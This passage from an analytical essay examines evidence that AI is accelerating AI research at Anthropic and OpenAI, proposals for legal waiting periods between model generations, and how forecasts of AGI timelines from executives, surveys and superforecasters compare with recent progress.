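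Tadepalli also disagrees with the second step. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. If both double, progress becomes twice as fast, but doubling labour alone would make it only 2^0.55 = 1.46 times as fast, which is less than half of the increase. On this basis, he puts AI's share below 50%, compared with METR's 80%. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing was not the cause, but computing for experiments is a separate input. However, if Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, some of the chips' contribution should be attributed to AI too. The right share therefore depends on the question, and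 someone deciding whether to restrict chips needs Tadepalli's version.

A doubled pace doesn't by itself show that AI caused it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April, and linked it to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. People could have invented that new method without AI's help. METR likewise thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. OpenAI's perplexity curve, which steepened in February 2026, is consistent with a speed-up elsewhere but doesn't show what caused it either.

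Outsiders mostly have to trust METR's claim about the cause. METR writes that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to keep it from helping competitors. Even the doubling is hard to see from outside. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who looks only at released models could argue that there was one jump and otherwise no change of pace; the change is clearer when unreleased models are included. But METR had no stake in a high number, and its researchers had not expected one. Ryan Greenblatt, whose model of research Tadepalli borrowed, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

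METR's doubling and the 9% estimate from Cunningham and colleagues can both be right. The condition for an explosion is about what would happen if chips and staff stopped growing, but at Anthropic both kept growing. A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still add a lot to growth that has other causes. A test of the stronger claim, that the loop can sustain itself, would be whether the pace doubles again sooner and without a matching rise in computing power.

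Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is met when capabilities improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI helped much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its filing for the stock market listing that it might meet this threshold imminently. Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed a separate early-warning threshold.

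### Should someone slow it down?

The people running these companies now say they want limits. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that safety work needs time to keep up with capability. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), dated 30 November, proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of the most advanced models. Amodei still considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he expects great benefits from the technology.

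The speed limit is a waiting period between finishing a model and using it to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily begun with 14 days. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the company has also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment.

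Such a rule has theoretical support. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) consider a technology that people come to understand partly by using it and partly by waiting. They prove that the best worst-case guarantee comes from a cap on the technology's growth rate that regulators adjust as they learn. A waiting period is a cruder tool, but it sets a minimum time between generations, which prevents capability from becoming infinite in a finite time. A minimum of 14 days would still allow 26 generations a year, and one of 90 days would allow four.

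Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician, compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and wants the driver to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that a runaway process might need six more generations of Claude. A 14-day wait for each would total 84 days, but the actual delay would be shorter because the previous model can keep working in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants a pause followed by an attempt at an international agreement.

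OpenAI's data suggest that when a rule restricts a single model, researchers shift much of the computing power to other models. On 7 August the company restricted work with its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, one set of experiments used 59% less computing power on Astra-class models, but the power going to other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the drop. Tadepalli concludes from his own analysis that a waiting period for the newest model could have the same result unless it also covers computing power.

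Altman now supports common limits too. He told his interviewers in December that he was not highly confident full recursive self-improvement would go well for people, Stanciuc reports. A week earlier he had written that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future. The company still aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028, though it admits that it does not yet know how to get safely from there to full recursive self-improvement. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that on the September weekend when OpenAI published its research figures, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily. These positions are compatible if the limits bind every company at once, but until they do, each company has an excuse to continue.

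### Who sets the pace outside the laboratories

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt that capability matters most. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, from November 2026, they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it ends in superintelligence. They argue that because people and organisations change more slowly than models, they will set the pace of AI's effects. They would therefore work on reforming institutions and making society more resilient, and they consider resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

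Evidence from the laboratories doesn't refute this view, since METR measured progress on well-specified tasks in a company that had reorganised itself around AI. Few hospitals or ministries have done that. The view is less reassuring about the AI companies themselves. If AI speeds up its own improvement mostly inside a few firms, slow institutions elsewhere won't hold it back, and they will have less time to prepare for what those firms produce.

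Slow testing can hold back the effects of AI as much as slow institutions can. Suppose a biology laboratory comes up with ten hypotheses a month and has the equipment to test ten. If AI doubles the number of hypotheses but the equipment stays the same, the laboratory will have 120 untested hypotheses after a year and will have tested no more than it would have without AI. It gains only if AI also helps it choose the most promising hypotheses to test.

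The growth model predicts such a backlog when labour becomes plentiful but experiments don't. AI research suffers from this less than most fields because its experiments run on computers and many finish within days, while a drug trial takes years.

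## Forecasts of when AI will surpass people

Forecasters' dates for AI overtaking people are decades apart, partly because they disagree about how much bottlenecks like slow experiments matter. The press most often repeats 2030. That date comes from Altman's September 2025 interview with *Die Welt*, in which he was asked when there would be a superintelligence smarter than people in every respect.

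Altman answered a narrower question. He said GPT-5 was already smarter than him in many ways, but couldn't do a lot of things that people find easy. When the interviewer pressed him to name a year, he said he would be "very surprised" if there were no extraordinarily capable models by 2030 that "do things that we ourselves cannot do". *When Sam Altman Predicts a ‘Superintelligence’ Might Arrive* (2025), a repost of Politico Magazine's account, describes him as wary of such predictions unless someone prods him long enough. Fortune (2025) introduced the same sentence as his boldest prediction yet about when AI will surpass human intelligence. That description fits the interviewer's question better than Altman's answer.

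### Altman's sentence, word by word

"By 2030" is the clearest part of Altman's forecast, though it could mean the end of 2029 or the end of 2030. "Very surprised" sounds confident but isn't a probability, since people say it about both one-in-ten and one-in-a-hundred chances. "Extraordinarily capable" has no threshold. The most important word is "things", because Altman did not say "everything" and a few things would be enough.

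On the weakest reading, the forecast had already come true when he made it, since by 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold was predicting protein shapes far better than any person could. It is a prediction only if it means something like "AI will settle important questions that capable people have tried and failed to settle". That happened in 2026, at least three years early. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists the Riemann proof among several results from ten days in November and concludes that "the threshold has clearly been crossed", although researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

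That human help doesn't count against Altman's forecast, because he never said that AI would work alone. In the same interview he said that within a couple of years AI might plausibly make scientific discoveries "that humans cannot make on their own", and that this would start to feel like superintelligence. Alpöge didn't prove the Riemann hypothesis on his own either, since he had Claude's help. People had gone 167 years without finding a proof, which is about as strong as evidence for "cannot" gets, though nobody can show that they would never have found one.

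In the headlines' version, Altman's forecast comes true only if AI is better than people at everything. That has not happened yet, since AI agents were failing most freelance projects as recently as mid-2026. If people are still better at some kinds of work in 2030, that version will have been wrong, but Altman's own sentence will still have been right.

### Dates from named people

Quiroz-Gutierrez called Altman slightly less optimistic than his rivals, because Amodei expects AI to beat people "in almost everything" by 2027. But Amodei's claim is much larger than Altman's, so the earlier date doesn't show that Amodei expects faster progress.

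The table gives the predicted event with each date. Hassabis's forecast comes from The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), and Legg's from a Digg report of 25 November. According to Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026), Nathan Benaich, an investor who publishes a yearly review of the field, ended his latest list of predictions with "AGI 2027". Kurzweil has a long-standing bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine will pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029.

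| Forecaster | Event | Date | Probability | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk (January 2026) | AI smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 | None given | Founded xAI |
| Amodei | AI beats people "in almost everything" | 2027 | None given | Runs Anthropic |
| Benaich (October 2026) | AGI, undefined | 2027 | None given | Invests in AI companies |
| Legg (November 2026) | "Minimal AGI" | Before 2028 | 65%, provisional | Co-founded DeepMind |
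| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | None; this is an aim | Sells AI |
| Hassabis (October 2026) | AGI with every human cognitive ability | Late 2028 to late 2029 | None given | Chairs DeepMind |
| Kurzweil | Machine passes a long Turing test | 2029 | None, but he bet on it | Writes books on the subject; works at Google |
| Altman (September 2025) | Models do things people cannot | 2030 | "Very surprised" otherwise | Runs OpenAI |
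| Kurzweil | People merge with AI | 2045 | None given | As above |

Everyone in the table has something to gain from excitement about AI, and only Legg gives a number that could be scored. Forecasting researchers usually score a forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Legg's penalty for saying 65% is (1 − 0.65)², or about 0.12, if Minimal AGI arrives before 2028, and 0.65², or about 0.42, if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% gets 0.25 either way. Legg is therefore taking a modest risk, and one miss would not show that he was a bad forecaster.

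Legg and Hassabis founded DeepMind together, and their dates are compatible because they define AGI differently. Legg uses "Minimal AGI" to mean an agent that can do the kinds of cognitive work people typically can. Hassabis's definition includes the best of human abilities. He has proposed training a system only on what was known in 1911 to see whether it could derive general relativity, a test very few people could pass. Legg's forecast is also unusually old. At the end of 2011, long before language models could hold a conversation, he wrote on his blog that he expected human-level AI around 2028.

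OpenAI's March 2028 date is a target, and the company will decide for itself whether it was met. The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes regular forecasts, uses the "Automated Coder" as its milestone for automated programming. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. No company will face that exact choice, but the definition excludes tools that merely help programmers. Lee lists 2028 as the April forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's leaders, and the group's dates have since moved slightly earlier.

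### What the surveys asked

Surveys include people with less of a commercial stake in AI. The best known is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project of the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the panel began with 339 experts. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Most of them qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

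Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the round held between 20 April and 11 May. AGI meant an AI system on the market that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it could cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. They also estimated the year in which this would happen, assuming it did.

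The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive this century and, assuming it does, a median year of 2050. The median superforecaster also said 80%, but 2047. Without that assumption, the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. They put a 75% chance on arrival by 2065 if AGI comes this century, which makes the overall chance by then 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%, so even odds come around 2057. These combined figures are approximate because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly. The experts also gave a one-in-five chance by 2039.

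Anthropic compared its employees' expectations of AI with the public's. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of the staff who responded, but 39% of US adults, expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the samples were 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults, and most questions were the same for both groups. Employed adults expected AI to be able to do the work that takes up an average of 28% of their working hours by 2030, while staff expected 75%. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

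The research group AI Impacts has run the largest surveys of AI researchers. In 2023 it questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), their combined forecast was a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. For "full automation of labor", the 50% date was 2116, compared with 2164 in the earlier survey.

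Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a smaller survey that they carried out in 2012 and 2013.

| Survey | Event | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | A machine can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
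| AI Impacts, 2023 | For any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if this century |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047, if this century |

### Why the answers are decades apart

Much of the spread in forecasts comes from differences in how well they require AI to perform. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI models' performance on text-based tasks from the US government's catalogue of jobs. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to over 70% in summer 2025. The odds of success therefore rose from 1.5 to about 2.3 in 15 months. If the odds keep multiplying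 at that rate, the success rate will reach about 93% by mid-2030, within the paper's projected range of 88% to 97%.

But success in that study only requires work of minimally sufficient quality, while LEAP's AGI has to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every non-physical occupation. The date therefore depends on the hardest occupation. Suppose there are 300 such occupations and AI has a 99% chance of mastering each of them by some year. If those chances were independent, the chance of mastering all of them would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The true figure would be higher, because progress in one kind of office work usually helps with others. Still, someone can expect AI to do nearly all office work by 2035 and consistently forecast LEAP's AGI for 2050.

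The AI researchers gave a slightly earlier year than the LEAP experts, although their goal looks harder because "every task" in the AI Impacts definition includes physical work such as plumbing and surgery, which LEAP leaves out. Perhaps the researchers pictured software when they read "every task".

The gap between 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation is even stranger. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the later date to adoption, because full automation would require businesses to deploy the machines. But AI Impacts counts full automation as reached once machines "could be built" to do any occupation, whether or not anybody uses them. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation, and the two dates should be about the same. Different respondents answered the two questions, and those asked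 about "every occupation" evidently imagined something much more remote than those asked about "every task". I think this 69-year gap is the best reason not to put much trust in any one survey date.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the two questions and recommends against quoting a single median. The surveyed researchers thought it unlikely (20%) that full automation would be feasible by 2048 and likely (80%) that it would be by 2103. This is a more accurate summary than "2047". AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that critics underestimate how robust the survey's method is, partly because an earlier write-up described it so briefly. But good sampling would not resolve the disagreement between the answers to the two questions.

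Smaller changes of wording also affect forecasts. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which an event has a given probability, and others for the probability by a given year. The second version tends to produce later dates. In LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios for AI by the end of 2030 and asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each one as the best match. Its first report wrongly presented the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. Somebody who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 25% while giving rapid progress no chance. After readers objected, the institute corrected both the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. Another critic complained in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert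 AI Panel” survey* that even the slow scenario was ambitious, which left no option for people who expected very little.

Forecasts also depend on who is asked. People who expect AI to change everything soon are more likely to take a job at Anthropic, and most of its employees presumably own shares in it. Employees also see models before the public does. But part of the gap between staff and the public comes from differences in their current work rather than in their beliefs about AI's future. Among people who already use AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of US adults said that it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less. Anthropic's employees write a lot of code, which AI does well, so their prediction that AI could do 75% of their hours is about a different job from a nurse's. The question about a Nobel-level discovery is about the same event for everyone, so the gap of 52 percentage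 points there is a real disagreement. Sacher and colleagues also found that people in both groups who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment, and that this relationship was very similar in strength in the two groups.

Most forecasts also assume that nobody will deliberately slow AI down. In Axios' *First look*, Kokotajlo and his co-authors propose an international agreement to delay superintelligence until 2040. If governments adopted it, a forecaster who had predicted 2030 would be wrong even if they had judged the technology correctly.

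Forecasts also move with the news. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks a group of well-known forecasters. In 2025 only one of them, Benjamin Todd, moved his date closer. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it closer. Forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should already have made it, so a run of revisions in one direction suggests that people react too slowly to evidence or copy each other. LEAP's forecast of 2050 predates the autumn's proofs, and I expect the next survey to give an earlier year.

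### Forecasts that have come due

Two recent attempts to grade AI forecasts seem to contradict each other. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by early September and marked four as missed because AI had not done what the forecaster predicted in time. The one that came true was a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, experts, the public and Todd himself had mostly expected slower progress than occurred.

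Both can be right because they graded different forecasts. The Ledger collects the loudest public predictions, which tend to come from enthusiasts, while Todd looked mainly at numerical forecasts by panels. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the result favors his view, although he counts his own forecasts among the failures. The table lists cases from both, plus one from much earlier.

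| Forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1958: a computer will be world chess champion within ten years | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 | 29 years too early |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: AI will outdo radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them | Hospitals still train and employ them | Too early |
| Musk: AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | People still did better at many intellectual tasks | Too early |
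| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | AI wrote most code at the leading laboratories by late 2026 | Too early |
| AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems around 2054 | It did so in September 2026 | 28 years too late |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026: METR's longest 80% time horizon reaches 3.4 hours by the end of the year | A model reached 3.1 hours by 8 May | Too slow |
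| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026 | They passed $100 billion in July | Too slow |

The biggest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would take three decades to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. AI solved one of that kind in less than two years. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He credits Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, as one of the few who foresaw the progress, in a July 2025 forecast that Marcus called "pure fantasy".

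The exact wording of the question matters here as well. LEAP's early panelists gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or help to solve one, by 2040. They correctly considered this more likely than not, but still left a 40% chance that it would take more than 15 years. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), a question on a public forecasting site, requires the AI to operate independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Its median forecast was December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. The Riemann proof counts for LEAP but wouldn't count on Metaculus, because Alpöge steered the search for it.

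Forecasts of benchmark scores also underestimated AI progress. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. It had reached 94% by September 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted a 2026 score of 14% on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. Todd reports that AI reached 53% before 2026 began. One of his explanations is that people misjudge progress at the low end of a scale. If a score has just doubled from 2% to 4%, people naturally guess that a model at 10% will next reach 12%, but the equivalent step would be another doubling, to 20%.

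Forecasts about the wider economy have been much more accurate. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. Radiology is an early example of the difference, since AI became good at reading scans long before hospitals considered replacing doctors. The record is therefore a reason to expect AI to gain new abilities sooner than the panels predict, but not to expect employers to act on them sooner.

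Todd found the executives only a little too optimistic. Things they expected in six months took six to 18, or one to three times as long. If that ratio held over longer periods, Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine, and AGI by his definition would arrive between 2028 and 2035. Extending a rule of thumb from months to years is risky, but the range still ends well before the experts' 2050. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo's group published in 2025 and that many readers found wildly aggressive, has also held up well. Events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described. Its revenue forecast was too low, putting the leading company at a yearly rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual rate was around $65 billion.

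A good record of forecasting benchmarks and revenue doesn't prove that someone can predict when AGI will arrive. Benchmark and revenue forecasts can be checked every few months, so forecasters can learn from their errors, but nobody has yet seen AGI arrive. The main answer that Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave can't be checked until the 2040s.

Benaich will grade himself much sooner, since he writes in *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) that he returns to his predictions every year. Lee reports that Benaich marked two of last year's ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong, under a rule that a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them. "AGI 2027" has no conditions, so Benaich will need to choose a definition before he can mark it, and his choice would be more convincing if he made it before seeing the results.
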